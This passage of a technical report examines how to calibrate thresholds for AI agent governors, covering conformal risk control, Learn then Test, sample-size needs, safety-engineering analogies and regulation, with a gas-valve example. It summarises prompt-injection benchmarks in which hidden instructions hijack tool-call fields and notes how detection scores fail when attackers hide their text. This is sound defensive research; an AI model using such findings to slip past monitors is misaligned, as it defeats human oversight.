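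3. The choice of τ* treats all n + 1 cases alike. If the next case is equally likely to be any of them, its expected loss at τ* equals their average loss, which is at most α.

In their derivation, Feng and colleagues apply the third step directly to τ̂, although they chose τ̂ without using the next case. Their result is correct, but proving it requires the second step, which works only if loosening the threshold can never reduce the loss.

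The third step also needs the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent cases from an unchanging process satisfy this. At the plant, a new detector, a change of season, an updated model or extra leaks added to enlarge the calibration set could break exchangeability. Feng and colleagues can give more weight to past cases from the apps the agent now uses most, but they don't claim this fully restores the guarantee.

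### Harm per proposal and harm per executed action

The 1% budget in the example is a share of all proposals. Nine harmful actions are 1% of executed actions if the governor executes 900 of the 999 proposals, but 4.5% if it executes only 200. Both thresholds meet the budget, so a governor that rarely acts can meet it despite a high error rate among the actions it executes.

Feng and colleagues' formula bounds harm per proposal, but they write that a budget of 0.01 ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which is a stronger guarantee. An owner who took this literally could accept an error rate among executed actions several times higher than intended.

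In Feng and colleagues' results, the choice of denominator changes which system looks safer. The main test, Harm-150, has 150 risky tasks in 29 phone apps, such as sharing a password document or buying something with one tap. With CORA, harmful executed steps made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed steps, so CORA would meet a 5% budget, which they used in other tests, only on the first measure. The phone agent AutoGLM without CORA had a lower rate per step, 3.58%, but a higher rate per executed step, 6.42%. CORA did more harm in total, even though its actions were safer on average, because it executed far more of the steps (79.8% against 44.4%).

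These figures have their own problems. By the paper's definitions, harm per executed step can never be lower than harm per step, yet the paper reports 0.34% per executed step and 0.40% per step for GPT-5. For two of the three categories of harm, the automated judge that labelled harmful steps had instructions to answer "no" when evidence was insufficient, which would tend to understate the harm. Because people wrote the tasks independently of the calibration data, the test measures how well the threshold transfers to new material, which the guarantee does not cover.

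A test closer to the theory used 1,075 held-out steps and a permitted error rate of 5%. The rule set the threshold at 0.952, at which the agent executed 90% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed. But in a comparison of two versions of the Diagnostician, the same threshold gave an error rate of 5.67%, above the permitted rate. These percentages correspond to 26 harmful steps among 967 executed in the first test and 61 among 1,003 in the second. If both tests used the same steps, 35 of the 36 extra executions were harmful.

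Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference. The Diagnostician may have released actions that the Guardian had stopped. The guarantee would not cover those actions, because it applies only to the Guardian's threshold. If a component or a person can overrule the gate, the calibration losses have to include the actions released that way.

### Learn then Test

Most owners will care about the executed error rate, but it can either rise or fall as the threshold tightens, as the ten past cases at the plant showed. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the original paper on the method, proves that for such quantities the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. Replacing the error at each threshold with the worst error at any stricter one restores the guarantee, but it wastes coverage unless the error rate already rose almost steadily as the threshold loosened.

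Two newer papers extend the theory instead. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) no longer requires a loss that moves in only one direction. It requires stability, roughly meaning that one more case barely affects the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the risk can exceed the target.

*Learn then Test* (2021) avoids the difficulty by testing each threshold separately. The test starts from the assumption that the threshold is unsafe, so that more than a share α of executed actions are wrong. If the governor would have executed m independent past cases and got k of them wrong, the p-value is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer when the true rate is exactly α:

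p = Pr(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k).

The threshold passes if p is at most δ, the risk of a false pass that the owner accepts, often 0.05.

An engineer who tests many thresholds on the same data and keeps the most permissive one that passes is more likely to choose an unsafe threshold that passed by chance. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Results from the same test cases are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

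The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing usually keeps more coverage. The engineer decides the order in advance, normally from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. Suppose the plant has 2,000 past proposals and wants at most 1% of executed closures to be wrong, with δ = 0.05:

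| Threshold | Closures executed | Wrong closures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 350 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 1 | 0.040 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 1,100 | 4 | 0.015 |

With the Bonferroni correction, each p-value has to be at most 0.0125, so no threshold passes. With fixed-sequence testing, 0.95 and 0.90 pass but 0.85 fails, so the engineer stops there and sets the threshold at 0.90. The result at 0.80 looks better than any of the others, but the engineer cannot use it because it comes after the failed test.

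Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple testing. The engineer can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the same approach for recommendations, starting with short lists and lengthening them until the test fails. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that Learn then Test can also control several risks at once. A plant could therefore use it to limit both false closures and missed leaks.

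CORA's rule would easily accept the 0.80 threshold. With 2,000 proposals and a 1% budget, it allows 19 harmful executed actions, and there were only four wrong closures. The gap comes partly from the denominator and partly from the type of guarantee. Conformal risk control guarantees that the budget holds on average over the calibration sets the plant might have collected, whereas Learn then Test gives 95% confidence in the particular threshold the engineer chose. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the same rule as CORA to a model's answers. With 300 past cases and a 6.5% budget, it allows 18 wrong answers, which limits the expected risk to 19/301, or about 6.3%.

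The difference is large in the example with 999 cases. Suppose no two scores are equal and there are enough harmful proposals to use up the whole allowance of nine. About 46% of possible calibration sets would then give a threshold whose true rate is above 1%. Lower rates from the other sets would bring the average down to 1%, but a plant has only one calibration set. To be 95% confident that the rate per proposal is at most 1%, it could allow only four harmful actions in 999.

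### When no useful threshold passes

No method can meet a strict budget with a poor model unless the governor holds back many cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share μ of all proposals is wrong and at most a share α of executed ones may be, the governor must hold back at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. A perfect score would reach this minimum by holding back only wrong proposals. One language model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in text. For a 10% target, it would have to hold back at least 15.6% of its outputs, and more with an imperfect score. An owner can calculate this before doing any calibration and may find that the model needs improving first.

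Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six openly available models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. At strict targets, three versions of the statistical test certified thresholds for only 51, 72 and 80 of them. The choice of test made some difference, but usually there was no threshold to certify. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target, the thresholds failed to meet the target in 14 of 16 cases. The two datasets were not exchangeable, so a more careful calculation on the first would not have helped.

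### How many cases a claim needs

When p is small, ruling out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence takes about 3/p independent trials without a failure. If the true rate is p, the chance of n such trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 0.05 or less.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
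|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Showing that the governor is wrong less than once in 1,000 actions takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. Conformal risk control can work with a 0.1% error budget from only 999 cases, if none of the executed ones was harmful, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average.

Only cases above the threshold count towards an executed error rate. If the governor would execute one proposal in ten, 3,000 executions require 30,000 proposals. A plant where the model proposes closing the valve once a week would need 58 years to collect even 3,000 proposals. The plant could simulate leaks instead, but the result would apply only to simulated leaks unless someone showed that the model responds to real leaks in the same way.

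The trials also have to be independent. Forty proposals during one leak share the same wind and detectors, and probably the same mistake, so they are closer to one trial than to 40. The plant can count each incident once and treat it as a failure if any action in it was wrong. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a task together when they split their data, so near-copies don't appear in both the calibration and test sets. This split doesn't make the steps within the calibration set independent, so their 1,075 steps may carry less information than 1,075 separate cases.

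### Averages that hide an unsafe action

Suppose 50 of the plant's 999 proposals are for reopening the valve. The rule allows nine harmful executed actions in total, and all nine could be reopenings. The overall rate would be 0.9%, within the permitted rate, but the rate for reopenings would be 18%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem inside individual tool calls. A call to send an email has fields such as the recipient and the body. Text from a stranger's web page may properly influence the body but should never set the recipient. The paper groups fields by role, such as target (where something goes), credential, command and content. It counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the governor lets the change through.

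If a role accounts for a share q of all fields, an overall budget α allows a violation rate of up to α/q in that role. Target fields made up about 12% of fields in the study's data, so a 1% overall budget could allow about 8% of target fields to be violated. On InjecAgent, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, a governor with a 10% overall budget had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

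Rahman and colleagues fix this by applying the conformal formula to each role separately, giving each its own budget and threshold. They tested the method on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, a second benchmark of the same kind, a single threshold with a 10% overall budget let through violations in 10.5% of target fields for GPT-4o, while separate thresholds let through none.

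The protection lowered task completion. With no defence, attackers got at least one high-risk field through in 39.7% of attacked runs, and agents completed 35.1% of tasks. With role thresholds, no attack succeeded, but completion fell to 9.9% when the governor rejected suspicious calls and to 25.2% when it restored suspicious fields to a trusted value instead. A simpler defence with a fixed threshold let 2.1% of attacks through, and agents completed 27.2% of tasks with rejection and 32.3% with restoration. The runs were recordings, so the agents could not respond to blocked calls, and completion in live use could be different.

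Most of the benefit seems to come from setting a separate threshold for each role, not from the conformal formula. When Rahman and colleagues applied thresholds unchanged to new models and attacks, both fixed and conformal thresholds for each role met the 2% budget in every condition, while a single conformal threshold met it in 57.5% of conditions. After recalibration on the new conditions, the formula raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%.

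A valid threshold limits errors whatever the quality of the score, but a poor score reduces coverage and can make the threshold nearly useless. When attackers avoided leaving their exact text in readable content, the AUROC of one detection score fell to 0.39, worse than chance. Recalibrated thresholds still kept violations far below the permitted rate, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

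Separate thresholds also need more data. Rahman and colleagues had only 91 credential fields across all six models, enough to support a limit of about 3% with 95% confidence. A 1% limit would need about 300, so they set one threshold for credentials, targets and commands together. The guarantee then covers only the group as a whole, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because the more numerous targets could mask credential violations.

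An owner who wants 95% confidence that every class meets its budget must also divide the 5% risk of error among the classes. With three classes, each gets about 1.7%, and the number of failure-free trials needed to support a 1% limit rises from 299 to 408 per class.

### Errors over many steps

Long tasks can fail often even when each action has a low error rate. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 50 succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

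The calculation depends on whether steps fail independently. With a 1% failure rate per step, a 50-step task fails 1% of the time if the steps always fail together and 50% of the time if they never do. Testing whole runs measures the task failure rate directly, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs themselves are independent. Supporting a task failure rate below 1% takes 299 failure-free runs, or 14,950 steps, which is about as many steps as it would take to support a rate below one failure in 5,000 for each step.

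*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a harm budget can be ineffective if it is set in the wrong unit. If an agent leaks a private file once in a run of 100 actions, the harm rate per action is 1%, even though the run failed. In tests on AgentDojo with two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, a threshold calibrated on harm per executed action kept that rate within budget. But at three of the four settings shown, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no governor (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%).

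Their own method, CARB, replays each recorded run, finds where the governor would have stopped it, and checks whether any harm had happened by then. It applies the conformal formula to these results, treating each run as one case. Average harm per run stayed within budget for both models. At strict budgets, the governor achieved this by stopping almost every run, especially with the newer model.

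Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also calibrate whole runs, for agents that retrieve documents, call tools and then answer. Each step gets a risk score Sⱼ, and the score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

This formula assumes that failures are independent, but here it is only used to rank the runs. The conformal rule then sets the threshold from the recorded outcomes of complete runs, so the guarantee does not require steps to fail independently. A second component gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones, and is more conservative when few past runs do.

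The case for scoring whole runs is that a final answer can look sound when it rests on the wrong document or a faulty tool result. A threshold on the final answer's score can control errors visible in the answer, but not the hidden failures behind answers that look right. Opoku and Banahene tested this by calibrating on easy conditions and then making retrieval and tools less reliable. The target was 0.08, and the table gives the share of runs that the governor accepted and that had failed somewhere:

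| Test | Final answer only | Prompt or retrieval only | Whole run | Whole run with adjustment for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 0.104 | not tested | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Simulated retrieval and tools | 0.104 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval on public questions | 0.317 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Question-answering pipeline | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Live agent loop | 0.355 | 0.145 | 0.229 | 0.055 |

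The question-answering pipeline provides the best evidence for whole-run scoring, which had lower risk than final-answer scoring even though it intervened in fewer runs (55.0% compared with 58.8%). In the live loop, whole-run scoring alone missed the target by a wide margin and did worse than the simpler prompt-or-retrieval method. Only the full method met the target, by intervening in 86.4% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for final-answer scoring.

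Opoku and Banahene define risk as a share of all runs, and count a run as zero if the governor intervenes. In the live loop, the full method accepted 13.6% of runs, and accepted failures were 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. Meeting the 8% target therefore does not keep the failure rate among accepted answers below 8%.

None of these tests used a commercial language model, and the "live" loop ran on public text with simple scripted tools. Conditions were also deliberately changed to break exchangeability, so the exact guarantee did not apply. Opoku and Banahene offer an approximate guarantee that adds a penalty for the distance between old and new conditions. On simulated data, their estimated margin for changed conditions had a median of 0.675, more than eight times the target. They treat a margin of that size as a warning to intervene more and collect new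 data. They also propose an alarm that stays valid however often someone checks it, which a threshold calibrated once does not provide.

Recorded runs are also harder to use when the governor has a warn tier. Yu and colleagues prove that replaying a run matches live operation if both start from the same state, chance events turn out the same way, and the governor stays silent and changes nothing until it stops the agent. A warning, a changed prompt or a retry violates the last condition and can alter what the agent does next. At the plant, an operator who gets a warning may close a different valve or send someone to look, and the recorded readings then no longer show what would have happened. To calibrate whole incidents with the warn tier in use, the plant needs records of incidents in which operators received the warnings.

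## Thresholds taken from physical limits, standards and habit

Nuclear engineers, aviation authorities and hospitals were setting thresholds for safety-critical decisions long before language models could control equipment. A reactor trips at a set percentage of its rated power, a collision warning sounds a set number of seconds before two aircraft would meet, and a nurse calls a doctor when a patient's score reaches a set number of points. These thresholds are not confidence scores, but a designer can still borrow some of the reasoning behind them.

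### Reactor trips

A reactor trip is an automatic shutdown that starts when a measurement, such as power, crosses a setpoint. US regulations require the setpoint to be chosen so that the shutdown corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), endorses a method for calculating the setpoint.

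The calculation starts from the analytical limit, the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes the trip happens. Because instruments are not exact, the trip has to happen at a lower reading. Suppose the analytical limit is 110% of rated power. The measuring channel has three independent random errors of up to 2, 1.5 and 1 percentage points, and it may also read low by a constant 0.5 points.

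1. The usual way to combine independent random errors is the root sum of squares: √(2² + 1.5² + 1²) = 2.69.
2. The constant error, or bias, adds directly: 2.69 + 0.5 = 3.19.
3. Subtracting the total from the limit gives the setpoint: 110 − 3.19, or about 106.8%.

The three random errors add up to 4.5 points, but independent errors rarely all reach their largest values in the same direction. If heat in the instrument cabinet caused both of the first two errors, they would not be independent. Adding those two directly before combining them with the third would lower the setpoint to about 105.9%. Too large a margin would make a reactor running at 100% shut down for harmless fluctuations.

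Under the standard the NRC endorses, the estimate of each random error must cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Engineers can meet this by using the largest error in 59 independent measurements as the estimate. If a range covers only 95% of errors, the chance that all 59 fall inside it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Engineers with too little data must use a bounding estimate and document the basis for it.

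Instruments also drift between calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of the instrument's range every six months, and the plant calibrates every 24 months. The total is 1% if the drift is always in the same direction and 0.5% if the drifts in the four periods are independent. The NRC describes past discussions with industry over which calculation to use.

According to the standard, whether a large or a small error estimate is "conservative" also depends on its use. A large estimate is safer for setting the trip, but a small tolerance is safer for testing the instrument later, because a wide one could hide a fault. Likewise, an engineer should allow for a large calibration error when setting a confidence threshold, but investigate even a small one when checking the score in use.

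According to the NRC, many older nuclear plants had limits that were not based on a consistent, formal analysis. When operators later did the calculations, some found that the results conflicted with the setpoints in their calibration procedures.

### Adding a margin to a confidence threshold

A confidence threshold can have the same kind of margin. Suppose the consequences of error justify a repair only if its probability of working is at least 0.75, and tests show that the score overstates this probability by at most 0.05. The threshold should then be 0.80.

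For the gas valve, the margin might instead lower the closing threshold, which the earlier cost calculation put at 0.317. If the score can understate the probability of a leak by 0.05, an owner who wants the valve closed whenever that probability reaches 0.317 should set the threshold at 0.267. Safety always favours the lower setpoint in a reactor trip on high power, but a governor's owner has to choose which error the margin should prevent.

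The comparison with a reactor has two weaknesses. Too much power damages a reactor, but nothing physical happens at a confidence of 0.80, so the number to which the margin applies has to come from the consequences of errors or from an error budget. The size of the margin is also harder to establish, because engineers can test an instrument across the temperatures and pressures it will operate in, whereas a learned score may be least accurate on a kind of case that nobody thought to test.

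Using the physical limit directly, alongside the score, is often better. Suppose the plant's safety analysis requires the valve to start closing before gas reaches 60% of the lower explosive limit, and the detector can read up to 7 points low. A fixed trip at 53% would close the valve whatever the model's score. The score could trigger closure earlier but could not delay it. The owner would have to decide in advance whether this trip overrides the rule against closing the valve while someone is working on it.

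Time can also be a physical limit. According to *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*, safety-critical decisions in power electronics need a response within 100 milliseconds, but a round trip to a cloud server takes 200 to 800 milliseconds. Cherifi therefore runs the model at the charging station, where it typically produces the first token of its answer in 28 to 48 milliseconds, but finishing the answer takes longer. To show that a system meets such a limit, an engineer has to add up the delays from sensing, the complete decision, communication and the physical action.

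### Seconds to a collision

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a last resort against mid-air collisions and is fitted to at least 25,000 aircraft. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, describes its two levels of alert. A traffic advisory tells the pilots to look for another aircraft and prepare. Training slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration instruct pilots not to manoeuvre in response to it. A resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. They must follow it even if it contradicts an air traffic controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

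The first alert resembles the warn tier. The second is close to the act tier, since a person carries out the instruction but has very little discretion. The thresholds are times to the closest point of approach, because a fixed distance would give much less warning of a fast aircraft than of a slow one. They vary with altitude:

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Distance setting | Vertical separation sought |
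|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nautical miles | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 | 300 ft |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 | 350 ft |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 | 400 ft |
| 20,000 to 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 | 700 ft |

Below 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS II gives no resolution advisories. The distance setting deals with aircraft that approach each other slowly. If r is the distance between them, v their closing speed, D the distance setting and τ the time threshold, the horizontal test for a resolution advisory is

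(r − D²/r) / v ≤ τ.

At 30,000 feet, two aircraft closing at 480 knots meet this test when they are 4.9 nautical miles apart. At a closing speed of 30 knots, they would not meet a test based on time alone until they were 0.29 nautical miles apart, when a small turn could bring them together almost at once. With the distance setting, they meet the test at 1.26 nautical miles. A second test checks whether they are also close in altitude or soon will be.

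The time threshold has to allow for how long the pilot and the aircraft take to respond. TCAS II assumes that the pilot reacts in five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. From level flight, this moves an aircraft about 210 feet within 15 seconds of the warning and 710 feet within 35 seconds. An earlier warning allows more separation, but it requires predicting further ahead and raises more unnecessary alarms, a trade-off that EUROCONTROL acknowledges in describing the settings. Prototype collision-avoidance systems from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but evaluators concluded that they would raise too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports for pilots to trust them.

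Some unnecessary alarms come from missing information. Most resolution advisories occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, because TCAS II does not know that the autopilot is about to stop the climb or descent. Its designers shortened the warning only for some encounters. For an aircraft in level flight at 30,000 feet, they cut the time used in the altitude test from 35 seconds to 25, which gives the other aircraft longer to level off. A designer who finds many false alarms of one kind should look for a missing input or a narrower rule before changing the threshold for every case.

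Aviation also defines a nuisance alarm exactly. Above 10,000 feet, a resolution advisory is a nuisance unless the aircraft would otherwise have come within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same moment. Only recordings can establish this, so pilots must not try to judge it during the encounter. A plant that wants to count false closures needs an equally clear definition, because without one a technician who finds a very small leak could reasonably record the closure as either right or wrong.

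### From fixed times to a cost table

The successor to TCAS II is a family of systems called ACAS X. Its version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, gained approval for European airspace in March 2025. Its developers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, instead of writing time thresholds for each altitude. They assigned penalties to outcomes such as collisions and alerts. A computer then worked out which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a lookup table. In flight, the system estimates the other aircraft's position and speed, allows for uncertainty in that estimate, and uses the table to choose an advisory.

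This is the cost-based method applied over time, so the system can also compare acting now with waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision has a cost of 10,000 and an advisory has a cost of 1. An advisory now would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, so its expected cost is 1 + 1, or 2. If the system waits one second, there is a 5% chance that it will still need to issue the advisory, which would then leave a 1 in 500 chance of a collision. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 × (1 + 20), or 1.05, so the system should wait. If the chance of needing the advisory were 30%, the expected cost of waiting would be 6.3 and the system should advise now. The expected costs are equal when that chance is about 9.5%, which is therefore the threshold for these costs and probabilities.

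The plant's cost calculation compared logging, warning and closing at a single moment. If another gas reading is due in two seconds, it may be better to wait for it, and this kind of calculation would show when waiting is better.

FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a draft circular, calls the new method "risk-based". ACAS Xa has none of the altitude bands or distance settings in the table above, although its designers intended it to alert at similar points. In a 2020 proposal, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported that ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% in simulation compared with TCAS II, with fewer unnecessary alerts. Moving one threshold on the same measurement could not have reduced both collision risk and unnecessary alerts. The result depends on how well the simulated encounters represent real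 ones.

Katz (2025) counts both systems among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted. That acceptance rested on more than their derived thresholds. Manufacturers have to meet detailed performance standards, and successive versions of TCAS II corrected faults that appeared in service. A governor with a carefully derived threshold but no operating record has only part of this support.

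### A hospital score with two ways to trigger

NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, helps UK hospital staff recognise patients who are deteriorating. The Royal College of Physicians published it in 2017. Nurses give 0 to 3 points for each of six signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. They add 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen, so the maximum score is 20.

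A patient who scores 5 or 6 in total needs an urgent assessment and at least hourly observations. A patient who scores 7 or more needs continuous monitoring and an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. A score of 3 on any one sign also means hourly observations and a review by the patient's medical team, even if the total is below 5. For example, a patient who takes 25 breaths a minute but is otherwise normal scores only 3 in total but still needs this review.

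The evidence for the total score is fairly strong. Smith and colleagues (2013) tested the original NEWS on almost 199,000 sets of observations from acute medical patients. Its AUROC for predicting death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours was 0.87. That supports using the score to rank patients by risk, but it does not show that the thresholds should be 5 and 7. Lowering a threshold identifies more patients in danger, but it also means calling doctors to more patients who would have been fine.

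Jarvis and colleagues (2015) measured the extra work caused by the single-sign trigger in the original NEWS. Calling a doctor whenever one sign scored 3, as well as for totals of 5 or more, increased doctors' workload by 40% and raised the number of serious outcomes detected from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or about one more every 11 days. Patients with a total of 3 or 4 that included a 3 for one sign were also at lower risk than patients with a total of 5. NEWS2 keeps the trigger, but the patient's own team decides whether to escalate further.

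These results are a reasonable argument against automatically calling a doctor for every extreme sign. They are weaker evidence against having any such trigger, because an average across six signs can hide one that matters a great deal. The outcomes are also hard to interpret, because if a doctor responds to a high score and the treatment works, the records may make the call look unnecessary.

The NEWS2 thresholds of 5 and 7 work because the score ranks patients well and hospitals know roughly how to respond at each one, even though the points are not probabilities (7 out of 20 does not mean a 35% risk). The plant's owner could choose an alarm threshold in the same way. In the ten past cases, lowering it from 0.80 to 0.60 would add three alarms and catch one more leak, and the owner can judge whether that is worth the operators' time.

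### Thresholds published for AI systems

Recent work on AI gives very different grounds for its thresholds. The seven examples below, all from work published in 2026, include experimental settings as well as values proposed for use:

| Work | Published values | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| Cherifi's charging agent | 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 | Boundaries used "in practice", with no derivation given |
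| *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* | Six sets of round numbers, such as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 | Candidate values, tested against a standard set beforehand |
| Wu and Lim's agent with Jev | 0.50 to 0.95 | Trial values, with results reported for each |
| Vendor example discussed by Zabolotnii | 0.6, on a weighted sum | An introductory example in the documentation |
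| Feng and colleagues' phone agent | 0.952, on a risk score | Past cases and a 5% error budget |
| Derner's robot gate | About 0.95 against danger, 0.83 against ambiguity | The operator's cost table |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment | 0.75 | A stated cost ratio of 4 |

These examples are too few and too loosely chosen to show how common each practice is, but they show that similar thresholds can have quite different support. Cherifi's 0.90 is close to Derner's 0.95, but an owner who disagrees with Derner's value can change a cost and recalculate it. The published account of Cherifi's work gives no way to recalculate his value, although his abstract describes the agent's thresholds as "learned".

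Round numbers are common in both TCAS II and NEWS2, and they are acceptable as thresholds if someone has compared them with the alternatives. Wu and Lim's results show how coverage and errors change between 0.50 and 0.95, so an owner could have good reason to choose a round value from their table. Without such results, a reader given a threshold of 0.85 cannot tell whether 0.80 would have caused twice the harm or none.

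Calculated thresholds still depend partly on habit. Feng and colleagues' 0.952 depends on a 5% budget that is as round as any threshold, and the nuclear standard's 95% coverage with 95% confidence is also a convention. But calculating the threshold makes the convention easier to discuss. Few plant managers could say whether 0.952 is acceptable, but they can say whether one harmful action in 20 is.

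A threshold inherited from another system is therefore a poor default, even if it worked well there. If the plant borrowed 0.90 from the charging agent, it would be using a value set for a different score, a different mix of cases and different consequences. It could still include 0.90 among the values it tests.

### What the law and safety standards require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no confidence threshold at which a system may act alone. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components used in supplying gas, water, heating or electricity. The plant's governor could be high-risk if the plant supplies gas to the public. If the plant only burns gas in its own process, other parts of the Act might still cover the governor through product-safety law.

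Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. These thresholds are pass marks for tests, such as a maximum rate of false closures, and need not be the scores at which the governor changes tier. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The provider has to set and justify the numbers under both articles. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

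The lawmakers did include numbers elsewhere. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. When a high-risk system matches a person's face or other biometric data at a distance, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm. The main general standard, IEC 61508, predates the current generation of AI. For software at its three higher safety levels, it recommends against using AI to correct faults. A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), discusses how AI can form part of a safety function and which properties engineers need to examine. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers similar topics for road vehicles. Neither document sets a general confidence threshold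 for action, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, as a technical report, contains guidance rather than requirements.

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for failure, which a designer could easily mistake for confidence thresholds. For a safety function that operates only occasionally, safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1) requires an average probability of dangerous failure on demand below 0.1, and SIL 2 requires one below 0.01. A confidence threshold of 0.99 does not show that a governor meets SIL 2. If the valve's safety function is to stop gas escaping, the dangerous failure is leaving the valve open during a leak, and raising the threshold makes that more likely.

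Six of the ten past cases were real leaks. The governor leaves the valve open in two of the six with a threshold of 0.80, a failure rate of 33%, and in five with a threshold of 0.95, or 83%. Even at 0.60, it misses one, which is too many for SIL 1 before counting leaks that the model never noticed or valves that stick. To show with 95% confidence that the governor's own failure rate is below 10%, the plant would need 29 independent leaks without a miss. Showing that it is below 1% would take the 299 calculated earlier.

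## Designing the warning and approval tier

The earlier calculation assumed that a warning uses 5 units of an operator's attention and that the operator catches 80% of the leaks they are warned about. Both figures depend on what the system requires the operator to do, how many other requests are waiting and what happens if nobody answers.

### Notifying, asking and handing over

A notice gives a person information and needs no reply. An approval request needs a yes or no before the action goes ahead. A handover gives the person the whole task, including the choice of what to do.

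| | Notice | Approval request | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at the plant | Gas is rising at detector 4 | Close valve 3? | The operator takes charge of the suspected leak |
| If the person does nothing | The system carries on | A default applies | Nobody deals with the leak |
| Time needed | Enough to read it and step in | Enough to check the evidence before the deadline | Enough to understand the situation and act |
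| Information needed | What the system has done or will do next | The action's effects and the evidence for it | Everything the system knows and has tried |
| Authority needed | To interrupt the system | To refuse | To take any action the task requires |

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building software agents, offers two ways to involve a person in approving an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "user confirmation" lets the person approve the action as proposed, while "return of control" lets them change it or add context first.

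Approval requests often lack information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the missing fact may also lie outside the action. Closing valve 3 might be safe on most days but dangerous if a colleague has just closed the bypass. The operator therefore needs their own view of the plant as well as the model's summary.

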